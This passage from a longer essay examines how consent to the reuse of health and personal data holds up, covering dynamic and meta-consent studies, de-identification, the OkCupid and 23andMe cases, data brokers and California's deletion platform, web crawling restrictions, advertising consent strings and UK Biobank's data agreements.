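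*The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* reports that participants get a brochure at home, watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, and can put questions to an assistant before they fill in the consent page. To join, they must agree to certain items, such as storage in the biobank, and an assistant explains why to anyone who says no. They can choose freely whether CHRIS may share their data with defined partners, whether it may share them through research portals, whether it may contact them again, and what happens to the data when they die. They can change these choices online or by telephone.

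CHRIS aimed to recruit 10,000 participants and enrolled 13,393. When it invited some of them to join two smaller studies, 77% and 86% took part. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it contacted more than 4,000 people in a short time for a new study and obtained consent entirely online. Good recruitment could have other causes, such as local pride or the staff's command of the local German dialect, and CHRIS had no comparison group that used a paper form. Still, its record suggests that offering choices doesn't scare people away.

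Haas and colleagues report that only 22 of about 13,000 CHRIS participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018, typically within weeks of joining. The others may have been content, or they may have forgotten that they could change their choices. Either way, CHRIS is closer to broad consent than its label suggests. Mascalzoni and colleagues explain that participants consent to whole areas of research, such as heart and neurological health, and give specific consent only to the rules for access and sharing.

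*Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) looks back on twelve years of trials in different projects. RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and muscles, uses dynamic consent, and Haas and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's sharing choices stay stable. According to *‘CTRL’*, the Australian platform of that name lets participants choose among detailed options for future use of their data, say which results they want back, and change their answers later.

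The largest body of real choices comes from an Australian project that screened couples for genes that could cause severe disease in their children. Participants used a portal built on CTRL. Haas and colleagues analysed 18,212 of them. All could answer ten optional questions about later research, and 4,288 (23.5%) did so. The others gave broad consent on a different page. The table shows how many of those who answered said yes.

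| Question | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Universities may use my data | 78.2% |
| Not-for-profit organisations may use them | 78.0% |
| Governments may use them | 59.2% |
| Companies may use them | 33.7% |
| For health, medical or biomedical research | 82.2% |
| For general research and clinical care | 79.8% |
| For research on populations and ancestry | 68.2% |
| Tell me every time you share them | 57.5% |

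The layout of the website seems to explain much of the 23.5%, so the figure probably isn't the share of people who care about detail. Most participants had to open the questions from a dashboard, where the page was labelled "optional", and 91% of the portal users who made no choices never opened it. Another version showed the questions as a step in joining, and 75 of the 86 people who used it answered. In a pilot where a staff member sat with each couple, all 132 people answered. Haas and colleagues accept that broad consent was not necessarily what the people who made no choices actively preferred. If those people had answered as the 4,288 did, roughly 9,000 of them would not have said yes to companies. That is a guess, because people who go looking for privacy settings may be more cautious than most.

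The portal's records could also conflict. When 1,216 people opened the page and left without choosing, the software saved their answers as "unsure", although they had given broad consent elsewhere. A later holder who saw only one of these records would misunderstand what the participant had done.

Some volunteers used the controls to keep taking part on narrower terms. Nineteen respondents belonged to couples that had contacted the staff about data. They said yes to 26% of the questions, compared with 66% for all respondents, but they still joined the project despite their worries.

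About 7% of portal users who had made choices later changed one, and 61% of these changes came within an hour of the first answer. Later changes clustered in the week after people got their test results and in the period after an email announced that the portal would close. News had much less effect, as nobody reacted to a large data breach at a telecommunications company, and only one person made five answers more restrictive after a breach at a health insurer. People seem to reconsider when somebody writes to them about their own data, and rarely otherwise. The closing email told participants that their choices would become final when the portal shut. The project offered dynamic consent for about three years, but its data may be useful for decades.

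### Meta-consent

*Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public* reports how 1,510 people, mostly members of two long-running studies, wanted researchers to ask them about data sharing. Almost 42% wanted to be asked every time, with the option to say no, and 39% wanted to decide once on the original form. 9% wanted only to be told, and 5% saw no need to be asked. Any single consent model would therefore go against the preference of more than half of them.

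Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent in 2016 as a way round this. As Bruns and Winkler summarise it in *Dynamic consent*, a 2024 critique with the same main title as Kaye's paper, people choose how and when they are asked for consent. Ruth could sign once for university research on any disease and choose to be asked about each project that involves a company. The biobank would record her rule for each category and her answers to any requests. When a new use arose, staff would look up its category and either go ahead or write to her.

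Bruns and Winkler doubt that meta-consent is coherent. They argue that if it is meant to fix the defects of broad consent, it can't offer broad consent as one of the choices. This objection works only against people who think broad consent is never valid. Anyone who accepts, as Sheehan does, that a person can knowingly let others decide can offer broad consent alongside the other choices without contradiction.

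The more serious problem is that most people may never make the choice. The Australian portal came close to meta-consent because it let people either give broad consent or make the decisions themselves. Fewer than a quarter took up the option when it was on a dashboard, but almost everyone did when it was part of joining. Whoever designs the default will therefore decide for many volunteers. Meta-consent also shares the weaknesses of tiered and dynamic consent, because it needs categories that fit uses nobody has thought of and a reliable way to reach people who want to be asked.

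### What repeated asking costs

Kristin Solum Steinsbekk, Bjørn Kåre Myskja and Berge Solberg made the standard case against dynamic consent in 2013. They argued that repeated requests, about trivial projects as well as serious ones, would tire volunteers and deny them the option of taking part passively, and that more information doesn't in itself make consent better informed. They also thought that asking individuals to judge each project would weaken ethics review, because individuals would decide by personal preference what a competent committee should settle.

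Kaye and colleagues reply that this misdescribes dynamic consent, which is a tool for getting and managing consent of any kind. Someone who wants to sign once and hear nothing more can do so. That answers the complaint about passive participants, but only by letting most of them fall back on broad consent. The software does not remove the ethics committee, and CHRIS combines its consent page with strong oversight. A committee might still review projects less carefully if it knows that each volunteer can refuse, so it would be sensible for it to approve a project before anyone sends volunteers a request.

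Two sums, both illustrations with invented inputs, show how much depends on the number of requests and on the meaning of silence. Suppose a biobank sends ten requests, 90% of people answer each one, everyone who answers says yes, and silence means no. If answering one request has no bearing on answering the next, the share who have agreed to all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Any single project still has 90% of the volunteers. The 35% matters if the biobank removes people who miss a message, or if a developer wants one dataset for all ten purposes. Real losses would probably be smaller, because the same people tend to ignore every message. If the same 10% never replied, 90% would remain however many requests were sent. But 90% is a high response rate. CHRIS participants joined its two smaller studies at rates of 77% and 86%, which would leave 7% and 22% after ten requests, although taking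 part in a study demands more than answering a message. Those who remain may also differ from those who drop out, which can distort the research.

The other sum concerns one person's workload. If Ruth's data sit in fifty datasets, and each gets twenty new uses a year, she receives

$$50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$$

requests a year, or nearly three a day. At two minutes each, they would take her about 33 hours. She would soon click without reading, and her answers would be worth little as consent. Standing rules help a lot here. If she had set preferences that settled 95% of the requests, she would get fifty a year, about one a week. This only works if the fifty holders use the same categories, or she would have to set her preferences fifty times.

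Dynamic consent can also exclude people without internet access or confidence with computers. Kaye and colleagues suggest tablets in clinics, mobile versions, help from a relative or carer, and face-to-face contact alongside the website, but don't claim that these solve the problem. CHRIS participants can use the telephone, which seems the simplest remedy. The Australian data can't settle the question, because most participants were comfortable with technology. About 40% of those who made detailed choices had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 32% of Australians aged 15 to 74.

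Biobanks have costs too, including software, staff time and writing clear updates. Kaye and colleagues expect savings on recruitment to offset these in the long run. CHRIS offers a little support for this, since its film cut the assistants' explanations from about twenty minutes to five, though a biobank with a paper form could also show a film.

### Whether more choices mean more autonomy

Bruns and Winkler question whether dynamic consent is a "royal road" to research consent. They think its digital interface can be useful, but they dispute the claim that seeking consent to every study respects people's autonomy better than broad consent does.

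One version of that claim says that broad consent leaves people under-informed. Bruns and Winkler object that biobanks would then have to turn away people who want to give broad consent. They also argue that a biobank can keep people informed by telling them about each study and letting them withdraw, without asking for consent to each one. Kaufman's survey fits this argument well, since a website showing how the study used people's data did as much to increase willingness as the extra choices did.

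The other version is that people should control which studies use their data. Bruns and Winkler imagine a donor called Melvin who accepts one study and rejects another. He may have chosen on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or been unconsciously biased against the second study because a woman led it. They argue that respecting autonomy means respecting reflective choices, and that a system that acts on every click doesn't distinguish these from careless ones. They also think that many of the choices would be trivial, because such systems usually operate within one narrow project. And refusing individual studies is a poor way to get medicine to stop neglecting women's health.

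The Melvin example shows that a biobank needn't offer every possible choice, such as one based on the lead researcher's sex. It shows much less about refusals that people have actually made. If a patient turns down a blood test on a whim, the doctor still may not go ahead with it. Bruns and Winkler acknowledge that their point about unreflective choices applies to informed consent in general, which makes it an odd reason to prefer broad consent in particular. Accepting by mistake is also worse than refusing by mistake, because an accidental refusal loses a study one record, whereas an accidental acceptance lets somebody use data without the person's real agreement.

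Patients seem to want something between the two models. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* reports interviews with 13 members and 9 representatives of German patient organisations, mostly for rare and chronic diseases. Twelve spoke positively about broad consent, typically because research needs the data or because they wanted to give something back. On further discussion, many of the 22 objected to its long duration, its lack of a specified research purpose and the loss of control. One representative suggested renewing consent every five years. Another imagined an app with a few settings and thought people might become more generous once they trusted it. The members all belonged to organisations with their own data registries, so they probably trusted data sharing more than most patients do, which makes their criticism more striking.

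The interviewers propose "dynamic broad consent". A patient agrees once to broad research use. An app then regularly shows the patient which finished and planned studies use the data, and the patient can withdraw from everything or from a single study. This is very close to the informed version of broad consent that Bruns and Winkler accept, with selective withdrawal added.

The overlap model shows how it differs from asking about every study. Broad consent permits the uses in the stated field that the committee has approved, *F* ∩ *A*. Dynamic broad consent takes away *O*, the uses to which the person has objected:

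$$R = (F \cap A) \setminus O$$

If researchers must ask about every study, *R* contains only the uses to which Ruth has said yes. Silence adds nothing to either list, so an unanswered message leaves a study permitted under dynamic broad consent and forbidden under study-by-study consent. Dynamic broad consent therefore avoids the losses in the first sum, but it relies on the person getting the messages. If Ruth never heard of a study, her failure to object is no evidence that she accepts it.

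### Who would do the asking

Prinsen (2024), in *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, describes dynamic consent as a two-way arrangement in which participants keep control of their data and researchers return to them with information and a request for each new use. Prinsen observes that trust gets harder to build as research becomes more distant from the participant. In a reuse chain, this distance is also a practical problem, because the people who want the new use do not know whom to ask.

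Later holders, including the developer, know Ruth only by a code, and the repository's terms forbid them from working out who she is. This protects her privacy but also prevents them from asking her permission directly.

The developer could instead send a request describing its plan back along the chain, through the company and the repository to the biobank, which would write to Ruth and return her answer. This would work only if her code were kept through every merger of files and all four organisations cooperated. The biobank has a reason to take part, since its staff made her the original promise. But the company earns money by licensing records, and each request it relays can only reduce the number it may license. The biobank may also have no agreement with the company or the developer, so its staff could be asking for consent on behalf of organisations they have never checked.

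Sticky policies would remove the need to ask about uses that Ruth had already considered. If her settings excluded insurers, the developer could read that and comply without knowing who she was. For a use that her settings didn't cover, the developer would still have to ask her, and could do so only through the biobank. If the biobank closed its portal when the study ended, as the Australian project did, the developer could no longer ask her.

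## How brokers, company sales and public datasets lose the terms of consent

Ruth and the developer can't easily reach each other, so the developer depends on whatever terms arrive with her file. In the overlap model, every holder should pass on terms at least as narrow as the ones it received. Holders fail to do this in several ways, often without anyone breaking a law.

### Removing names to remove the need for consent

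In the United States, a hospital can often free records from its patients' terms by removing identifying details. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) normally requires a patient's written permission before a hospital sells their records, but it stops applying once the hospital has de-identified them. The hospital can do this by deleting 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and any date more exact than a year, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what is left. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The hospital can then sell the file for any lawful purpose without telling the patients.

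The Common Rule has a similar gap, which Rothstein and colleagues pointed out, and US guidance generally extends that gap to coded data if the researchers can't get the key. If Ruth's biobank were American and kept the key to itself, scientists who used the repository's copy would usually fall outside the rule, though a contract could still limit them to heart research.

In a case that led to a dispute, the University of Chicago's hospital shared several years of patients' records with Google. Google's researchers combined them with records from a hospital in San Francisco and trained models to predict deaths in hospital, unplanned readmissions and long stays. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren et al., 2018) reported the results, which covered 216,221 adult patients. Ethics boards approved the work without requiring the patients' consent.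 Google received no names, but the Chicago records kept the dates of treatment. HIPAA allows dates in research files if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019. He argued that Google knew enough about people's movements to match the dates to a person, and that the hospital had in effect sold his records after promising not to without permission. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he hadn't shown any harm. He didn't claim that Google had tried to identify him, and Google's agreement with the university forbade it from doing so. The court didn't decide whether the hospital had kept its promise.

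De-identified data is exempt because people can come to little harm from records that nobody can trace to them. That is a reasonable argument about leaks, but the exemption depends only on what is in the file, not on who gets it or what they do with it. The writers who defend research on medical records without consent at least require the research to have significant value for health. HIPAA has no such condition for de-identified data, so an insurer could buy the same file as a cancer researcher. In the overlap model, taking Ruth's name off her file doesn't change *R*.

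### A transfer with no terms attached

The simplest way to lose the terms of consent is to share data without passing them on. OkCupid, a dating service, did this with its users' photographs, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It allegedly gave another company access to nearly three million photographs, along with location and other information, with no contractual limits on their use. The company had no business relationship with OkCupid, but allegedly got the photographs on request because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The FTC's announcement doesn't name the company. Biometric Update, a trade news site, identifies it as Clarifai, an AI company that makes facial recognition software, and dates the alleged deal to 2014. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Clarifai had used the photographs to build a service that estimates people's age, sex and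 race from their faces.

OkCupid's privacy policy let it share personal information with service providers, business partners and related companies, and with anyone else only after telling users and giving them a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai fell into none of these groups and that OkCupid did not tell users. On the overlap model, Clarifai's permission was therefore empty. Clarifai could have discovered this by reading a public web page, whereas Ruth's developer would have to trace a form back through three earlier holders.

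Enforcement took more than a decade. In May 2022 the FTC went to court to make OkCupid's parent company, Match, hand over documents. It also alleged that OkCupid and Match had tried to conceal the sharing since September 2014, for example by telling the media and users that OkCupid wasn't involved with the recipient. The companies settled in March 2026. Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* (2026) reports that they paid no fine. The settlement order permanently bans them from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete personal data, and what their privacy controls do.

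The terms that the FTC announced all concern what OkCupid and Match tell people, and none covers the photographs that Clarifai received or any model it trained on them. This is because the charge was deception. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the FTC's case was that OkCupid shared data in a way its privacy notice hadn't disclosed. If the notice had allowed sharing with any company for any purpose, the FTC's case would have been much weaker, even though users would have been no more aware that their dating photographs might train facial analysis software.

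### Selling the company along with its data

A new holder can also acquire data by buying the company that has them. The genetic testing company 23andMe, which analysed customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks, held genetic data on about 15 million people when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million, according to the American public broadcaster OPB (2025). More than two dozen states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic information isn't the kind of property normally sold in a bankruptcy. The company reopened the bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. The court approved the sale at the end of June 2025.

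The court had asked the law professor Neil Richards to report on customers' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports that Richards couldn't "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policy and public statements. He recommended that customers give separate, affirmative consent before either bidder got their data. Failing that, the buyer could ask for their consent before using the data.

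Richards's reasoning resembles Dougherty's evidential account of consent, on which consent covers whatever the evidence shows a person meant to permit. According to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*, 23andMe added the word "bankruptcy" to its privacy statement only in June 2022, and millions of customers hadn't logged in since. Richards also noted that the company's frequent public promises about privacy were far more visible than technical language deep in the statement. On Dougherty's account, those promises count for more than a clause customers probably never saw, and a clause added after someone sent in their saliva is not evidence of what they meant at the time.

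The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) called the report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It accepted that requiring consent "feels" right but argued that doing so is out of line with business practice. Companies do routinely sell customer records along with the rest of the business, and a rule requiring fresh consent would leave less for creditors, including customers with claims over 23andMe's 2023 data breach. This is an argument about what the law should demand of a bankrupt company, and it doesn't show that the customers agreed.

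23andMe (2025) announced that the buyer, TTAM, would follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies in perpetuity, let people change their decision about taking part in research, and email all customers before the sale closed. Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) lists further conditions. Customers can permanently delete their data at any time, and any later buyer must adopt the same commitments. TTAM must set up a privacy advisory board and report to the state on request, and it may not share data with anyone connected to countries that federal law treats as a concern. TTAM will continue to let researchers at universities and nonprofits use de-identified data, according to The NonProfit Times' *23andMe Founder Launches Nonprofit, Buys Firm's Assets*.

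These promises preserve most of the old terms and, unusually, extend them to later buyers. The words "in perpetuity" are less reassuring, since 23andMe had revised its privacy policy many times. Their value depends on whether the new owner can revise it too.

Customers who disliked the sale could delete their data. The interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that nearly 2 million of the 15 million customers, about 13%, had asked for deletion since the bankruptcy filing. Fortune (2025) gives 1.9 million, or roughly 15%, so it presumably used a lower total. Either way, more than four in five didn't ask. Some of them were surely content, but others may not have heard, and customers told Richards how hard it was to delete their own accounts and those of dead relatives. WashU (2025), the university where Richards teaches, notes that his report called for safeguards on the use of dead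 people's data, because they can't delete it themselves.

AI makes such data more attractive to buyers. An expert interviewed by Time about the bankruptcy called it "a gold mine for many companies". In June 2026 Wojcicki wanted to expand from about 13 million users to 100 million, and said that "particularly in an AI world, you want hundreds of millions" (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users*, 2026). Someone who joined in 2012 to learn about their ancestry agreed to none of this, although those who opted into research agreed to something closer. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (2025), Ram, Prince and colleagues expect more commercial sales of genetic data and argue that American law doesn't fully protect it. Customers of the next company may not have dozens of states objecting or a founder bidding to buy it back.

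### How brokers join and resell records

Data brokers collect records from many places, and the terms of consent usually disappear when the records are joined. Their sources include property and electoral registers, court filings, warranty cards, surveys, loyalty schemes and phone apps, according to *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026). Brokers also buy from each other. Of the nine brokers the FTC studied in 2014, seven supplied data to one another, and one held about 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer.

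A broker first matches records that belong to the same person. Online advertisers have little use for a name and postal address, so the broker links them to something that identifies a device or account, such as a scrambled email address or a phone's advertising number. It then sorts people into labelled groups called segments, such as "visited a store within 30 days". When a segment reaches an advertising auction, Rijo explains, it consists of an identifier, a name and a value, alongside the name of the company that supplied it. It has no field for where the information originally came from or what the person had agreed to.

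*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 General Motors turned out to be selling customers' driving data to two brokers without consent. The brokers used the data to build risk scores, which they sold to car insurers, and many customers lost their insurance or paid more for it. General Motors settled with the FTC and can't sell individual customers' data for five years. The data took a route close to Ruth's, from a product someone was using, through a broker, to a score that an insurer used against them.

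Brokers also sell information about people's health. According to the law firm Baird Holm, the Texas company Datamasters bought and resold information on millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction, bladder incontinence and other conditions, for targeted advertising. California's privacy regulator fined it $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker and ordered it to stop selling Californians' information. The sales themselves wouldn't have broken that rule if Datamasters had registered.

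How much brokered data goes into AI training is mostly unknown. A California law, SB 361, requires brokers to report whether they sold or shared data in the past year with a developer of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It also requires them to report sales to foreign actors, law enforcement, the federal government and other states' governments. The regulator published the first register with these disclosures in March 2026, covering more than 500 brokers. Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) lists General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis among them.

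Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 brokers on the register that sell to generative AI developers. It adds that little is known about what developers do with the data, because no rule makes them disclose it. The true number of brokers may well be higher, because brokers register themselves and often ignore other reporting rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that a false entry costs a broker $200 for each day it stays on the register. Even so, Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, calls the disclosures "far from complete" in Stanford's *Study finds only 9% of data brokers follow California's privacy law* (2026). The question also covers only sales to developers of generative AI. Ruth's developer trains a model that estimates disease risk and generates no content, so a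 broker selling to it could probably answer no.

### What a deletion request can reach

People have no dealings with data brokers, so they can't easily opt out of each one. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined how 250 of California's 522 registered brokers handled privacy requests in 2025. An estimated 43% didn't let people use all their legal rights, and 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder. One broker's opt-out form required solving eight picture or arithmetic puzzles in a row. Only 9% of the 522 brokers published all the figures on privacy requests that the law requires.

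California residents can send a single deletion request to every registered broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that over 550,000 people, about 1.4% of the state's 39 million residents, had signed up by the beginning of October, when the platform covered over 650 brokers.

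A resident enters details such as a telephone number and email address, which the platform scrambles into codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so they learn nothing about people whose data they don't have. They must check the platform every 45 days and face fines of $200 a day for each unprocessed request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a new law, AB 883, shortens the interval to 30 days. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, a broker that gets the same person's information again must delete it again and may not sell new information about them.

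By early October, at least one broker had deleted information about 99% of the people who had signed up, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70% of them. These results suggest that the platform works much better than contacting brokers individually. They also show how widely people's records had spread among brokers.

DROP doesn't delete all the personal data that brokers hold or have sold. Brokers may keep exempt information, such as public records. They also find people by matching identifiers, so a broker holding Ruth's file under a code would report "record not found". The request goes to brokers, so an AI developer that bought the data last year wouldn't receive it unless it was a registered broker itself. At present, Californians can make a business delete only what it collected from them directly. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections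 by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, SB 923 will extend this right to information the business got from third parties. This will help a little, but a person would still have to know which developer to ask.

All these rules let people stop the trade in their data, but it can begin without their permission. In 2026 California's legislature went further and passed a bill to ban the sale of location, biometric and other sensitive information, but the governor vetoed it as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

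### Datasets that outlive their retraction

Public research datasets also lose their terms, even though they have no broker and are often free. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. Two of the datasets had been officially withdrawn in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, taken from the web without asking them, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus.

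Other researchers had already copied the images into new datasets. Some had corrected errors in MS-Celeb-1M and published the result under another name. Others had cropped images of people from the Duke video and arranged them for a different task, recognising the same person on different cameras. These derivatives stayed online after the originals had gone, and Peng and colleagues found that researchers kept using them. Microsoft had limited its dataset to non-commercial research, but people used the images to train models that they released under licences allowing commercial use.

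Later users learned very little from the retractions. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that the employee who ran the site had left, which gave nobody with a copy a reason to delete it. Duke was more open. The lead researcher, Carlo Tomasi, apologised because the team had filmed outdoors and put the data on an open website, neither of which the university's ethics board had approved. But his apology appeared in a student newspaper, where someone downloading a renamed dataset two years later was unlikely to see it.

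The people in these datasets had given no consent that could have survived. Later holders lost the collector's own limits, *T*₁ in the overlap model. Those limits still matter because the retraction was the only protection the people filmed had. Data with valid consent could lose its limits in the same way. If the aggregator merged Ruth's record into a file called "Cardio-Metabolic Benchmark" and the biobank later withdrew its dataset, a developer using the benchmark would have no reason to connect it to the withdrawn dataset.

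Peng and colleagues argue that responsibility for a dataset should therefore last its whole life and be shared beyond its creators. People who make derivatives, host files, or review papers could each check whether the original is still available and on what terms. This seems realistic for academic work, where reviewers can reject a paper that uses withdrawn data, but it would have less effect on companies that don't publish.

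### What a website's refusal covers

Many AI developers copy web pages in bulk for training data, so there is no first collector to ask about consent. Website operators can refuse mainly through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (automated page-copying programs) that should stay away. Obeying it is largely voluntary. Operators can also forbid copying in their terms of service, but crawlers don't read those.

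In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces the sources of AI training data, examined 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections. Website operators added restrictions quickly between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in one of the collections, C4, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. Terms and robots.txt files often conflicted, with a site's terms forbidding something that its robots.txt file allowed.

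Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, did similar work on images. They studied CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion links to captioned images, which users had downloaded more than two million times by July 2025. Its makers took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Because CommonPool is so large, the team analysed English-language subsets and scaled up the results. They estimate that about 122 million samples have a copyright notice or claim in the caption, the picture or the information stored with the file. Of 955 images they checked by hand, 106 had a watermark.

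The 50 websites that supplied the most images accounted for about 45% of the samples in these subsets. Around 60% of those images came from sites whose terms forbid automated copying. Lee and colleagues also checked which crawlers the sites' robots.txt files block. The table covers the smaller subset.

| Crawler | Samples from sites that name it | Share from sites that block it completely |
|---|---|---|
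| OpenAI's GPTBot | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| Common Crawl's CCBot | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| ByteDance's Bytespider | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 224,200 | Almost 100% |
| Google's image search crawler | 224,268 | 0% |
| All crawlers, by a general rule | 475,139 | 3.9% |

The percentages are high partly because sites usually name an AI crawler in order to block it. Of the 1.13 million samples from sites with a readable robots.txt file, about 48% come from sites that block GPTBot completely. Site operators seem to welcome search engines, which send them visitors, and refuse companies that want training data.

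These refusals don't stop someone who uses CommonPool. The dataset contains links, so each user downloads the images again from the original sites. The download tool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default, so rules against GPTBot or CCBot don't apply to it. Lee and colleagues suspect that many sites blocked CCBot only after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Blocking it then didn't remove their links from the dataset, so users still download images from those sites.

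CommonPool also gives the address of each image file but not of the page where the image appeared. Large hosting companies store many of these files, so a user who checks the terms at the file's address may find Amazon's terms instead of those of the photographer's website. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset makers include the page address, which would take almost no effort and would let later holders look up terms they currently can't find.

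Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, that would not mean the people on a page had consented, because whoever runs the website decides what the file contains. Lee and colleagues couldn't trace who owned each image, so they treated whoever had put it on a page as its owner, and they point out that website operators often don't own the data. The person in a photograph may be neither the operator nor the owner. In *A common pool of privacy problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found images of credit cards, passports and other identity documents in CommonPool, and a passport holder can't edit the robots.txt file of a site where someone else posted the passport.

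A website's decision to allow or block crawlers may not match what the people described on it want. A hospital could let every crawler copy a page about a named patient who would object. The discussion site Reddit has restricted crawlers while licensing its users' posts to Google for AI training, so its refusal protects a product it sells. Robots.txt files show how many website operators object to free copying, but they give almost no evidence of how many people described on those websites would object to AI training.

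### A consent signal that travels with the data

Online advertising already has what Kaye and colleagues proposed for biobanks, a machine-readable record of a person's choices that goes wherever their data go. IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018, as the GDPR came into force. It works like this:

1. Someone opens a news website, and a banner asks whether they accept a list of purposes, such as measuring advertisements or building a profile of them, and a list of companies, often hundreds.
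2. The banner's software converts the answers into a short code called the consent string. It contains a 1 or a 0 for each purpose and each company, with the date and the banner supplier's identity.
3. The software stores the string in the person's browser. When the website offers advertising space for auction, the string goes out with the information about the visitor.
4. Each company that receives it looks up its own digit and the digits for the purposes it has in mind. If it relies on consent, both must be 1.

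Write *b*ᵥ for the digit of company *v* and *c*ₚ for the digit of purpose *p*. The string then gives a precise version of the set *R*:

$$R = \{(v, p) : b_v = 1 \text{ and } c_p = 1\}$$

This is far clearer than "research into heart disease", and any number of companies can read it without contacting the person. But it can't tie a purpose to a particular company. A visitor who accepts two companies and two purposes accepts all four combinations, and can't allow one company only to measure advertisements and the other only to build profiles. The purposes also come from a fixed list, which includes developing and improving services. A company might take that to include training a model.

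In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) tested whether the consent strings matched visitors' choices. They visited 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with banners that used IAB Europe's framework. On 141 of these, the software recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. In closer tests of 560 sites, 236 had boxes ticked in advance and 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Of the 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected violation of European law. IAB Europe has since revised the framework, so today's figures may differ.

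A false consent string is probably worse than none, because a company that receives what looks like a valid yes has no reason to ask about the terms, as it would if they were missing. Companies that receive the data later can't check the answer, because only the visitor and the website know what happened at the banner. A biobank that attached Ruth's answers to her file would have the same problem if its staff ticked a box for her. Encryption could show that nobody had altered the answer later, but not that Ruth gave it.

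In 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000, finding that the framework broke the GDPR and that the association shared responsibility for it. IAB Europe argued that it only wrote the standard and never handled anyone's data. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case that a consent string, which records a person's privacy choices, is personal data protected by the GDPR if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address.

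The court also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller even without access to the data. A joint controller helps to decide why and how others use personal data and shares legal responsibility for it. But the court limited this role to the strings. IAB Europe is responsible for what websites and advertisers later do with people's data only if it influenced those uses too. In May 2025 a Brussels court applied the ruling, upholding the fine but finding that IAB Europe was not responsible for the advertising auctions. A body that designed a similar string for health data could therefore be responsible for how it records people's choices, while each company that read Ruth's string would be responsible for its own use of her file.

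## Research data agreements and the UK Biobank breach

A website that sends a consent string into an advertising auction has little control over the companies that read it. A biobank has more control because it can withhold data until the recipient signs a contract. If Ruth's biobank had required the repository to agree in writing not to pass on any data, the company and the developer would have had no legitimate way to get her file.

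### How an agreement carries consent forward

UK Biobank's data use agreement is called a Material Transfer Agreement. The Oversight Committee that UK Biobank (2026) set up after someone offered its data for sale in China describes the whole process in its report of June 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. A research institution shows that it has a record of genuine health research and doesn't operate from a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check the background of each researcher.
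2. The researchers describe their project and explain why it is health-related and in the public interest. An access committee reviews applications, with advice from ethicists at the University of Oxford.
3. The institution signs the agreement, which is not negotiable and normally lasts three years. It may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell, sub-license or give them to anyone unauthorised.
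4. Every year, each institution on the project reports who has access and attests that it is complying. UK Biobank compares publications with the approved plan and checks their authors against its list of registered researchers.
5. When the project ends, the institution deletes the data and confirms that it has done so.

The research data agreement is a licence without a right to sub-license. In the overlap model, the approved project falls within what the volunteers permitted, and the ban on onward transfer prevents later holders from widening the terms. The access committee also makes the decision on which broad consent depends.

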